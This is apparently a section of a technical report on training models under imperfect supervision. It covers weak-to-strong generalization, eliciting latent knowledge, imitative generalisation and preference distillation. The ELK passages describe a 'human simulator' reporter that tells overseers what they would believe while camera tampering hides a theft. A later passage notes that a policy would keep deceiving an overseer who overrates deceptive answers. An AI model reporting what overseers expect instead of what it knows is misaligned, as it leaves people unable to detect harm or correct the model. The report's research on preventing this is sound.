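In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this situation by using a small language model to oversee a more capable student, on tasks where they could still check the answers. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on these weak labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to measure the *ceiling*, the performance to expect from perfect supervision.

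Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

In a small test with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. One student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so it gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points over AlexNet, a PGR of 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, a gain of 7.6 out of 18.3 points and a PGR of 42%. The stronger student was more accurate but had the lower PGR, because bad labels lowered its accuracy more. PGR is therefore easy to misread without the accuracies beside it.

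The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The models answered 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chose the first move in chess puzzles, and predicted which response people preferred in the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
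|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Practice at predicting the text of the answers |

Although the students were trained to copy their supervisors, they nearly always outperformed them. But reward modelling, the task closest to what overseers do in practice, had the worst results.

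For chess, the team trained a slightly larger model on the smallest one's labels, used that model to label puzzles for a larger one, and so on. This *bootstrapping* helped because PGR on chess was high when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor and low when it was much larger. It added little on the language questions and nothing in reward modelling. For reward models, it worked best to train the student first to predict the text of the answers, ignoring which ones people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10–20 points. Like GRM, the reward model described earlier that keeps its word-predicting layer, this method uses ordinary text prediction to preserve or sharpen features that the labels alone might not bring out.

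Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of these reward models and did not train a policy against them, so the results don't show how well the models would resist exploitation.

### Overfitting within a single pass

The reward-modelling students saw each comparison only once, so they could not memorise examples through repetition. Even so, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, their accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of that single pass. They were learning the supervisor's mistakes as a rule they could apply to new comparisons.

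As with the gullible rater, held-back labels from the same supervisor can't reveal this. In an invented example, a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the ceiling is 90%.

| Student | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the supervisor's correct labels | 95% | 98% |
| Agrees with the supervisor's wrong labels | 40% | 70% |
| Agrees with the supervisor overall | 78.5% | 89.6% |
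| Is actually right | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| PGR | 72.5% | 38% |

A developer who validates on held-out labels from the supervisor sees the student's agreement with those labels rise by 11 points and keeps training, even though the student is losing almost half of what it had recovered.

Burns and colleagues measured the damage from overfitting by stopping training at the peak of true accuracy. On the language questions, this gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked. Early stopping based on weak labels therefore gained only about 5 of the 15 points. In reward modelling, stopping at the true peak typically added about 5 points.

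The team calls this stopping rule cheating because it uses correct labels, which a developer in this situation lacks. If experts can check 400 of the model's answers, a developer can measure an accuracy near 80% with a standard error of 2 points. That is precise enough to notice a fall like the one in the example, but not a fall of 1 point.

Burns and colleagues tried several standard regularisers (dropout, stronger weight decay, LoRA and averaging the weights over training) and saw no significant improvement, though they did not tune these methods thoroughly. They also point out that the students were rather bad at copying their supervisors. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Regularisation might matter more for a student that can imitate its supervisor well.

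### Rewarding the student's own confidence

The method that worked on the language questions gives weight to the student's own opinion. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. The *confidence loss* is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probability matches the target. The student's own hard verdict, $\hat f_t(x)$, is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The two terms are equivalent to training towards a single target, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x)+\alpha\hat f_t(x)$.

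Suppose the right answer is yes, the student gives it a probability of 0.9, and the supervisor gives it 0.2. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.2. With $\alpha=0.75$ and a threshold of 0.5, the target is $0.25\times0.2+0.75\times1=0.8$, so the student keeps its answer and becomes only slightly less sure.

Now suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the supervisor gives it 0.8. The target becomes $0.25\times0.8=0.2$, so training pushes the student further from the truth even though the supervisor was right.

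Whether the loss helps depends on whether the student or the supervisor is usually right when they disagree. Early in training in the invented example, the student disagrees with the supervisor on 21.5% of questions and is right on 84% of those, so favouring the student's answer usually helps. When the student is hardly better than its supervisor, it is right in only about half of their disagreements. This fits what Burns and colleagues found. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also helped little, or did harm, when the gap between supervisor and student was small or when larger models did worse on a dataset even with correct labels.

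The team raised $\alpha$ steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With a threshold of 0.5, the target always favours the student's answer once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, whatever the supervisor's label. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. After that, a weak label can make the student less confident in an answer but can't directly reverse it, so the student needs to have grasped the task by then.

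A student that rewards itself could also end up answering yes to everything. To prevent this, the team set $t$ so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes, which suited their balanced datasets. With other data, developers would have to estimate the right share from the weak labels. The approach is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, so it can't be applied directly to writing or programming.

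The confidence loss reduced overfitting. When the gap in ability between student and supervisor was large, choosing when to stop training by true labels instead of weak ones added about 15 points of PGR with plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. In a handful of cases, the student even agreed with the true labels more often than with its supervisor.

The confidence loss doesn't protect against a mistake that the student and supervisor share, perhaps because both learned it from the same text. Both terms of the loss then make the student more confident in the wrong answer. Before using the loss, developers could train a student without it and have experts judge a sample of the questions on which that student and its supervisor disagree, though this won't find the mistakes they share.

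### Filtering the supervisor's labels

Another approach is to remove the labels that are likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues trained only on the 5–20% of examples the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, offer the likely explanation that a filter removes hard questions along with bad labels. As they tightened their filter on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student's accuracy rose at first and then fell, although the remaining labels kept getting more accurate.

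Their method therefore has two stages. In the first stage, the weak model answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The filter keeps a question only if that answer is common enough, and the student trains on the remaining questions. In the second stage, the trained student answers the discarded questions, and its answers go through the same kind of filter. A fresh copy of the student then trains on both filtered sets.

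The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems, with PGR in brackets. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the weak model and the ceiling, calculated from the reported figures.

| Weak model and student | Gap | Plain fine-tuning | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 5.6 points | 75.2% (7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (121%) |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | 27.3 points | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) |

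Llama's PGR rose by 113 points although its accuracy rose by only 6.3, because the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling was so small. DeepSeek gained 10.6 points of accuracy with a much smaller rise in PGR. The Llama student's PGR also exceeded 100%, which is possible because the "ceiling" is the accuracy reached by training on one set of correct solutions, not the highest accuracy possible.

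The first stage clearly helped both students, but the evidence that the second stage helped is weaker. The second stage added 1.2 and 1.8 points on a test of 1,319 questions, where a single score has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.3 points, and the reported figures are the best across several filter settings. Scores on MATH also rose.

Agreement among ten answers measures consistency, so it can't detect errors the weak model makes consistently. If the weak model misreads a certain kind of question the same way nine times out of ten, a filter set at 80% keeps the wrong label, and the student may repeat the misreading on the discarded questions. The method works better for arithmetic slips than for a consistent bias in the overseer.

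### Which errors a student inherits

Simple mathematical models help to explain why a student drops some of its supervisor's errors and keeps others. Take a student that predicts with a weighted sum of fixed features and learns by gradient descent from zero weights. Any pattern in the labels can be split into directions, each a combination of features. After $t$ steps, the student has learned a share

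$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

of whatever lies along a direction, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ measures how much that direction varies in the data.

Suppose that the truth lies along a direction with $\eta\lambda=0.1$ and an equally large supervisor error lies along one with $\eta\lambda=0.005$. After 30 steps, the student has learned 96% of the truth and 14% of the error. After 500 steps, it has learned nearly all of the truth and 92% of the error, so early stopping works well here. If the two directions were swapped, the student would learn nearly all of the error before it learned much of the truth, and early stopping would hurt. This may well happen when the error is an overseer's fondness for long or agreeable answers, which the student could learn faster than the truth.

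The same picture helps explain *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new examples. This can happen when the errors are spread across very many directions, each of which hardly affects new predictions. David Wu and Anant Sahai proved in 2024 that, in an idealised classification problem, a student can do this even when its supervisor's labels are close to random guesses. A consistent bias isn't spread out in this way, so developers can't rely on the same result when the overseer has one.

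Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, apply this reasoning to the choice between several weak supervisors. In their main case, the student can represent some patterns fully and others not at all. Its mean squared error is then

$$\lVert Qf\rVert^2+\lVert Pe\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the truth, $e$ is the supervisor's error, $P$ keeps the part that the student can represent and $Q$ keeps the rest. The student inherits only the errors that it is able to express.

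The most accurate supervisor may therefore be the wrong one to choose. Suppose the student can represent the truth completely. One supervisor has a squared error of 2, all of it in patterns the student can learn. Another has a squared error of 5, but 4 of that is in patterns the student can't learn. The student ends up with an error of 2 if it learns from the first supervisor and 1 if it learns from the second. Li and Cai also describe two situations in which the supervisors' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

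Another of their examples shows that no amount of unlabelled data is guaranteed to settle the choice. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent coin flips, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. One supervisor predicts $2u+z+v$ and the other predicts $-2u+z-v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u+z$ from the first supervisor and $-2u+z$ from the second.

Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 if the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$, but lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 if the truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$. The inputs, the supervisors, their disagreements and the trained students are identical in both cases. Any procedure without correct labels must therefore be wrong at least half the time, in at least one of the two cases, about whether training raises or lowers the error.

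Little information is missing, however, because comparing students trained on $m$ supervisors leaves at most $m-1$ unknown directions, regardless of how many features the student has. The number of correct labels needed depends on those directions, not on the size of the student, so a modest set of expert answers can be enough to choose between a few overseers.

These results hold for squared loss and for students whose predictions are linear in the labels, such as a new final layer trained on frozen features. Fine-tuning a whole language model breaks the linearity assumption, but the practical lesson probably still applies. Developers who have several possible overseers and some expert labels should train a small student on each overseer's labels and compare the students against the expert labels, instead of comparing the overseers.

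### Reporting what the model knows

Large models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they are likely to be good at predicting what a human supervisor would say. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic, because they used small models as supervisors and their students had no comparable practice at imitating those.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines the worst case. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what a camera will show if the system takes certain actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the plans that look good. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera looks as good as one that protects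 the diamond. But the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the video.

The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on situations that people understand. Two different reporters would do well in that training. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* uses the predicted camera footage to work out what a person watching it would believe. The two reporters give different answers only when something has happened that a person could not detect, which is when the developers most need the truth.

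Any mistake in the training labels favours the human simulator over the translator, because the simulator predicts the mistake and the translator doesn't. If people mislabel 1,000 of a million examples, the translator's answers will differ from those 1,000 labels, while the simulator may match every label. More labels from the same people widen the gap. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if a billion examples were needed, the error rate might have to be as low as one in a billion.

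Labelling errors can favour a reporter that simulates human judgement over one that reports what the model knows. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that this problem is easier to reduce than it sounds. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. An AI critic could point out how the person might be mistaken. Developers could also look for the few examples that most strongly favour the simulator and check their labels again. But even with perfect labels, both reporters would fit the training data equally well, so training would need some other way to favour the one that reports what the model knows.

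### Penalties on the wrong reporter

Christiano and colleagues looked for a regulariser that would always favour the translator. For each proposal, they tried to imagine a predictor for which it would fail.

A penalty on complexity, such as weight decay or early stopping, may favour the translator over the simulator, but this advantage can disappear as the predictor becomes more detailed. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which stays the same size. The translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but that dictionary grows with the predictor's detail. The team's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that move around. A translator has to store the exact pattern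 of cells for each object, and as the objects get larger, these patterns can eventually take more space than the human rules about how objects behave.

Computation time gives the translator a different advantage. The simulator has to reason through a person's beliefs to answer even a simple question, whereas the translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached. This fails if the training questions require only fairly easy human reasoning, because the simulator's computation time then stays fixed, while a translator for a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables may have to check a great many of them. Harder questions don't always help. For example, neither reporter could decode an encrypted message, so training on one wouldn't favour either. The team still found this idea more promising than the complexity penalty, because a cleverly chosen dataset might keep the translator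 faster than the simulator.

They also considered which parts of the predictor a reporter uses. A predictor that processes events in order computes the final video last. The simulator needs that video, but the translator can stop once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. Developers could therefore penalise the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own.

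In the counterexample, a careful robber first tampers with the camera and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera shows a false picture, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that a person will believe it is. That shortcut may do no harm in training, but later it hides the kind of theft the reporter was meant to reveal.

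The Alignment Research Center later invited proposals from the public and received 197. Some of the ideas in its *ELK prize results* resemble defences from earlier in this report. One was a form of dropout in which each of many reporters sees a random subset of the predictor's activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose that each activation is kept with probability one half, that translation needs ten particular activations, and that any one of twenty separate pairs of other activations is enough to work out what a person will believe. A subset has only a $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, chance of containing none of these pairs in full, so 99.7% of the rare subsets that allow translation also allow simulation.

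Another proposal required the reporter's answers to change smoothly, much as gradient regularisation penalises steep rewards. In a series of robberies, a screen might go up in front of the camera a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and leaves no trace. The translator's answer would hardly change at that point, but the simulator's would flip from "stolen" to "safe". A smoothness penalty would catch this if the predictor represented similar events by similar states. But the predictor might instead store a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the state but completely changes what it describes.

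These counterexamples set a very high standard, because a single conceivable predictor is enough to defeat a proposal. They show that none of these penalties is guaranteed to work, but not how often the penalties would fail on models that people actually train. Christiano and colleagues say that their best guess at a practical method would use many of the same ideas. The argument about labelling errors is the most useful part for developers today, because it requires only a student that can predict its overseer, which current language models can often do.

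### Reading the answer from inside the model

According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to find out what a model knows is some variation on asking it. Researchers can also train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The probe's answer can differ from the model's written answer.

Burns and colleagues have some evidence that bad supervision damages a model's activations less than its output. On a subset of the language questions, a probe trained with correct labels on the original large model's activations averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, which was noticeably better than the weakly trained model's own answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore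 made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations. The probe still needed correct labels, so this approach still requires a better judge, but it may reduce how much judging is necessary.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes, standing in for an overseer's errors, whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. Linear probes on the middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one, including on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

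This is encouraging because the models' knowledge survived training that rewarded them for hiding it. But the case was fairly easy, because the models still had to answer correctly in other prompts, which encouraged them to keep the truth readily available. Training would not encourage this in a student whose overseer made the same mistake everywhere.

### Passing the knowledge to the overseer

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a different approach, based on a proposal by Christiano. Developers search for information that would let the overseer label the hard cases, instead of hoping that a student will generalise well from the labels of an overseer who lacks it.

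In the standard example, people have to identify dog breeds that they don't know. Every husky in a labelled set of photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in a second, unlabelled set are on grass. A network trained on the labelled photographs may learn that a white foreground means "husky". The method relies on the fact that people would find this rule absurd.

It searches for a set of written instructions, $z$, that maximises

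$$\log p(z)+\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i,z),$$

where $p(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions, and $p(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ is how likely they think label $y_i$ is for photograph $x_i$ if the instructions are right. Asking people about every candidate would take far too long, so developers train models to imitate both judgements. People then use the winning instructions to label a sample of the second set, and the final model trains on those labels. It never has to guess how to extend a rule from snow to grass, because people with the right instructions have already done that.

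Human judgements of plausibility can decide between rules that fit the data equally well, but biased data can outweigh them. Suppose people consider "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a million times as plausible as "a picture with white pixels at the bottom". The sensible rule then starts 13.8 nats ahead and wins if both rules explain the labels equally well. But suppose snow misled the labellers, so that the sensible rule gives each recorded label a probability of 0.90 and the snow rule gives it 0.95. The snow rule then gains 0.054 nats per photograph and overtakes the sensible rule after 256 photographs. Imitative generalisation addresses what the overseer doesn't know, so developers still have to find and correct the overseer's consistent errors.

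The method is a research proposal, and its hardest problem is how to write down $z$. Instructions for recognising a dog might fit on a page, but a text that conveyed everything a large network knows about images would be impossibly long. There is also no efficient way to search over such texts. One suggestion is to let $z$ be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this unit detects dog ears". People could then use the network without following every calculation.

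But the notes would have to be true. The label "husky" could fit the training photographs perfectly even if the unit it describes detects snow. People might notice that the unit responds without any input from the units for ears, tail or fur, and reject the label as implausible. It is much less clear that they would notice a false label in a network that predicts how proteins fold, where they have few expectations to check it against.

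## Distilling a judge's or a teacher's preferences

In the weak-to-strong experiments, students copied an overseer's verdicts, but reward models and larger language models can supply more detail. A reward model's scores show how much better one answer is than another, and a language model gives a probability for every token of an answer. Developers can train a policy to match these numbers instead of having it search for the highest reward. Matching the numbers has a natural end point, because the policy gains nothing by overshooting them. But the numbers may be wrong, and a policy can match them mainly on text where they have little to do with quality.

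### How direct preference optimisation goes to extremes

DPO treats the policy itself as a reward model. By the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the policy's implied reward for an answer is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, apart from a constant that all answers to a prompt share. The gap in reward between the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ is then

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right],$$

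and DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, which keeps falling as the gap widens. In a reward model, that inflates the scores. In a policy, it drives the rejected answer's probability towards zero.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* for the case where each answer appears in only one pair and the policy can set each answer's probability separately. Real training is closer to this case than it sounds, since most pairs have one label and the policy has billions of weights. A larger $\beta$ can slow the process but doesn't change the result.

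The preferred answer's probability can fall along with the rejected answer's. Suppose that $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives each answer in a pair a probability of 1%. A policy that gives the preferred answer 5.46% and the rejected one 0.1% has a gap of 4 and a loss of 0.018. A policy that gives them 0.0546% and 0.001% has the same loss, although it makes both answers much less likely than the reference model does. The remaining probability can go to answers that nobody has compared.

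Fisch and colleagues show where the preferred answer's lost probability goes in a toy policy that picks each word independently. Suppose raters prefer "the train leaves at nine" to "the train leaves at ten". Only the last word differs, so training raises the probability of "nine" in every position, and "nine nine nine nine nine" becomes more likely relative to the correct sentence at every step. The preferred answer loses probability fastest when the two answers are similar. Early stopping therefore has to compromise between pairs of similar answers and pairs of very different ones, which may still need more training.

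Dai and colleagues distinguish this failure from over-optimisation of a reward model. DPO trains on a fixed dataset and never uses a reward model to score new answers. It overfits to that dataset, and the resulting model can favour answers unlike any in it.

### Fitting the policy to score differences

The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose brings back the reward model but not reinforcement learning. They train an ordinary reward model $r$ on the comparisons and use it to score both answers in every pair, once, before policy training starts. The policy then minimises the average of

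$$\left(r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi(y_2)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the gap in scores is 1.1, as it should be when three raters in four prefer the first answer. With $\beta=0.5$, the loss is zero when the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is $e^{2.2}$, or about 9, times as large under the policy as under the reference model. If the policy increases that ratio further, the loss rises. The pairs need no labels at this stage, so developers can add as many as they like. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy.

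If the pairs covered every possible answer, the policy that minimised the loss would also be the best policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and would have the same weaknesses. In the earlier example, where the overseer overrates deceptive answers by 1 point, a perfectly distilled policy with $\beta=0.2$ would still deceive 60% of the time. Real pairs cover very few answers, and the loss does not directly constrain the policy's probabilities for the others.

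The reward model may also have memorised its labels and inflated the gaps between its scores. But the scores are at least finite, and developers can regularise the model with the methods described earlier.

### Training against a family of reward models

To allow for errors in the reward model, Fisch and colleagues use several, $r_1,\dots,r_k$, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

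$$\max_\pi\min_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives two answers equal probability. One reward model scores the first answer 2 points higher, which on its own would raise that answer's probability to 88%. Another scores it only 0.5 points higher, which would raise it to 62%. The pessimistic policy gives the first answer a probability of 62%.

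In practice, training minimises the distillation loss for whichever reward model the policy currently fits best, plus a penalty of $\gamma D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual one and averages over the reference model's answers, so it becomes very large if the policy stops giving answers that the reference model often gives. The penalty therefore directly counters DPO's tendency to make both answers in a pair very unlikely.

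The proof that this loss solves the pessimistic problem has a gap. It swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which is valid only if the family of reward models also contains every mixture of its members. Suppose one reward model puts the first answer 2 points ahead and another puts the second answer 2 points ahead. The pessimistic policy keeps both answers at 50%, because any shift lowers the expected reward under one of the models. The practical loss, with a small $\gamma$, lets the policy adopt most of either model's preference. With only a few separate reward models, the loss is therefore less pessimistic than the theory suggests.

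### Tests with skewed preference data

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on human preferences and used it as an oracle, first to relabel all the pairs and later to score the policies. They then picked training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. The oracle tended to score longer summaries higher, so the sets in which shorter ones usually won were the hardest to learn from.

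When the longer summary won at most half the time, every version with distillation beat DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed target for the gap, and distillation from the family of reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding the reversed KL penalty to plain DPO did no better than distillation, so most of the gain seems to come from matching the scores.

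The family worked because the team deliberately varied how much its reward models favoured length, training five of them on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. When the policy's own data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly fitted reward models that had learned to favour long ones. A family made from successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. This agrees with the earlier results on ensembles, but it also means developers have to suspect a particular bias before they can build a family to counter it.

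The team skewed only the choice of pairs, so every label in this experiment was still correct by the oracle's standard. The results therefore show that distillation helps with an unrepresentative sample, but not that it helps with a biased overseer. The gullible rater described at the start of the report always picks the answer that agrees with the user's mistake. Resampling couldn't correct that rater's data, because no subset contains the opposite preference.

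The gains were small without a deliberate skew. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the policy distilled from a family of reward models beat the starting policy in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% for DPO. When the two were compared directly, the distilled policy won 49.7% of comparisons and DPO won 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO, at 48.2% each.

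Later work supports using a separate preference model. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, asked why DPO works better in repeated rounds than in a single round on fixed data. In controlled experiments, a key factor was the explicit preference model used in the repeated versions. Zhang's method, DP3O, distils such a model's probabilities into the policy without the extra rounds, and has a tighter theoretical bound on its error on new data than DPO with ordinary labels. The advantage comes from lower variance. If three in four raters prefer an answer, a single rater's label will contradict the majority a quarter of the time, whereas a good preference model gives 75% every time.

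The preference model can also disagree with the labels, which *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among the method's problems. Distillation then follows the model, which is a mistake if the label was one of the few that caught a real flaw rather than an accident.

### On-policy distillation

A language model can also act as the judge. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, which it never saw in training. *On-policy distillation* avoids this mismatch. The student writes a response, the teacher only computes the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Several recent model families, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have used this method in training.

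Let $h$ be the prompt and the response so far, $\pi_S$ the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The usual loss is the KL divergence from student to teacher, often called the *reverse KL*. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$\begin{aligned}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)&=\sum_a\pi_S(a\mid h)\log\frac{\pi_S(a\mid h)}{\pi_T(a\mid h)}\\&=-\mathcal{H}(\pi_S)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}\left[\log\pi_T(a\mid h)\right],\end{aligned}$$

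where $a$ is the next token and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, which is higher when the student spreads its probability over more tokens. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising the teacher's log-probability plus the student's entropy. The teacher's log-probability plays the part of a reward, and the entropy term keeps the student from always choosing the teacher's favourite token.

With this reward, the best student has exactly the teacher's probabilities at any given point in a response. However, the loss covers only the points that the student's own writing reaches, and each update treats those points as fixed. A student that has produced text the teacher would never write can still match the teacher's probabilities from there, and so incur almost no penalty, by continuing in the same way.

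### When the teacher is a poor judge

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a teacher-student pairing that worked with one that failed. In the successful pairing, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers made by reinforcement learning, starting from the student model. In the other, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no chat training. The table gives results on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

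| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Reached the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B, teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

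The JustRL student gained 16.2 points and came close to its teacher's score. The Qwen3 student gained 5.2 points, but nearly all its responses ran to the limit of 8,192 tokens and 38% were severely repetitive, problems that its teacher's responses almost never had.

The cause was visible before training. Cui and colleagues had each teacher score responses from its untrained student, using the average over tokens of

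$$A_t=\log\pi_T(a_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_S(a_t\mid h_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ is everything before it. Training makes a token more probable if $A_t$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Under JustRL, the responses with the highest scores were more often correct and tended to be shorter. Under Qwen3-4B, the highest-scoring responses were almost never correct, and they were the longest and most repetitive. One of them repeated "T 10" 2,043 times. Teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters produced a similar pattern, so a larger teacher was not a better judge.

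A likely explanation is that repetition is easy to predict. After a thousand copies of "T 10", almost any language model gives a high probability to another. If student and teacher both give the next token a probability of 0.99, $A_t$ is zero. In ordinary reasoning, the student might give its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.3, so $A_t$ is about −0.5. The average of $A_t$ over the student's own tokens is minus the KL divergence, which can't be positive, so a score near zero is high. The token that starts a loop may receive a large penalty, but training averages over each response, so that token contributes only 1/8,192 of the average for a response that reaches the limit.

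This is the same kind of over-optimisation as with a reward model. The teacher's score is the proxy, and it fails on text unlike anything the teacher would write. Models that write well can still judge bad writing poorly, and a teacher's own benchmark results are weak evidence of how reliably it will score a much less capable student.

The usual training curves did not reveal the failure, because the loss settled as smoothly in the failed run as in the successful one. Both runs included a very weak KL penalty towards the untrained student. A stronger penalty might not have helped much, because the collapsed responses remained highly probable under that model, which presumably also tends to continue loops.

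### Two ways to prevent the collapse

Cui and colleagues kept the Qwen3-4B teacher and changed which responses it could reinforce. In one version, they ignored the loss on every response that reached the length limit. Response length and repetition rose at first and then came back down. In the other, they started from a student that had already had supervised fine-tuning on example responses. This student rarely wrote in loops, and the collapse did not occur.

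| Training | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained student | 1.4% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 10.2% |
| Ignoring responses that reach the limit | 13.2% |
| Starting from the fine-tuned student | 16.4% |

Ignoring the overlong responses added 3.1 points even though only about 10% of responses still contributed to the loss. The gain was 0.5 points with the 8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.6 points with the 30-billion-parameter teacher. The fine-tuned student was better before distillation started, so its 6.2-point lead over plain distillation isn't all due to avoiding the collapse.

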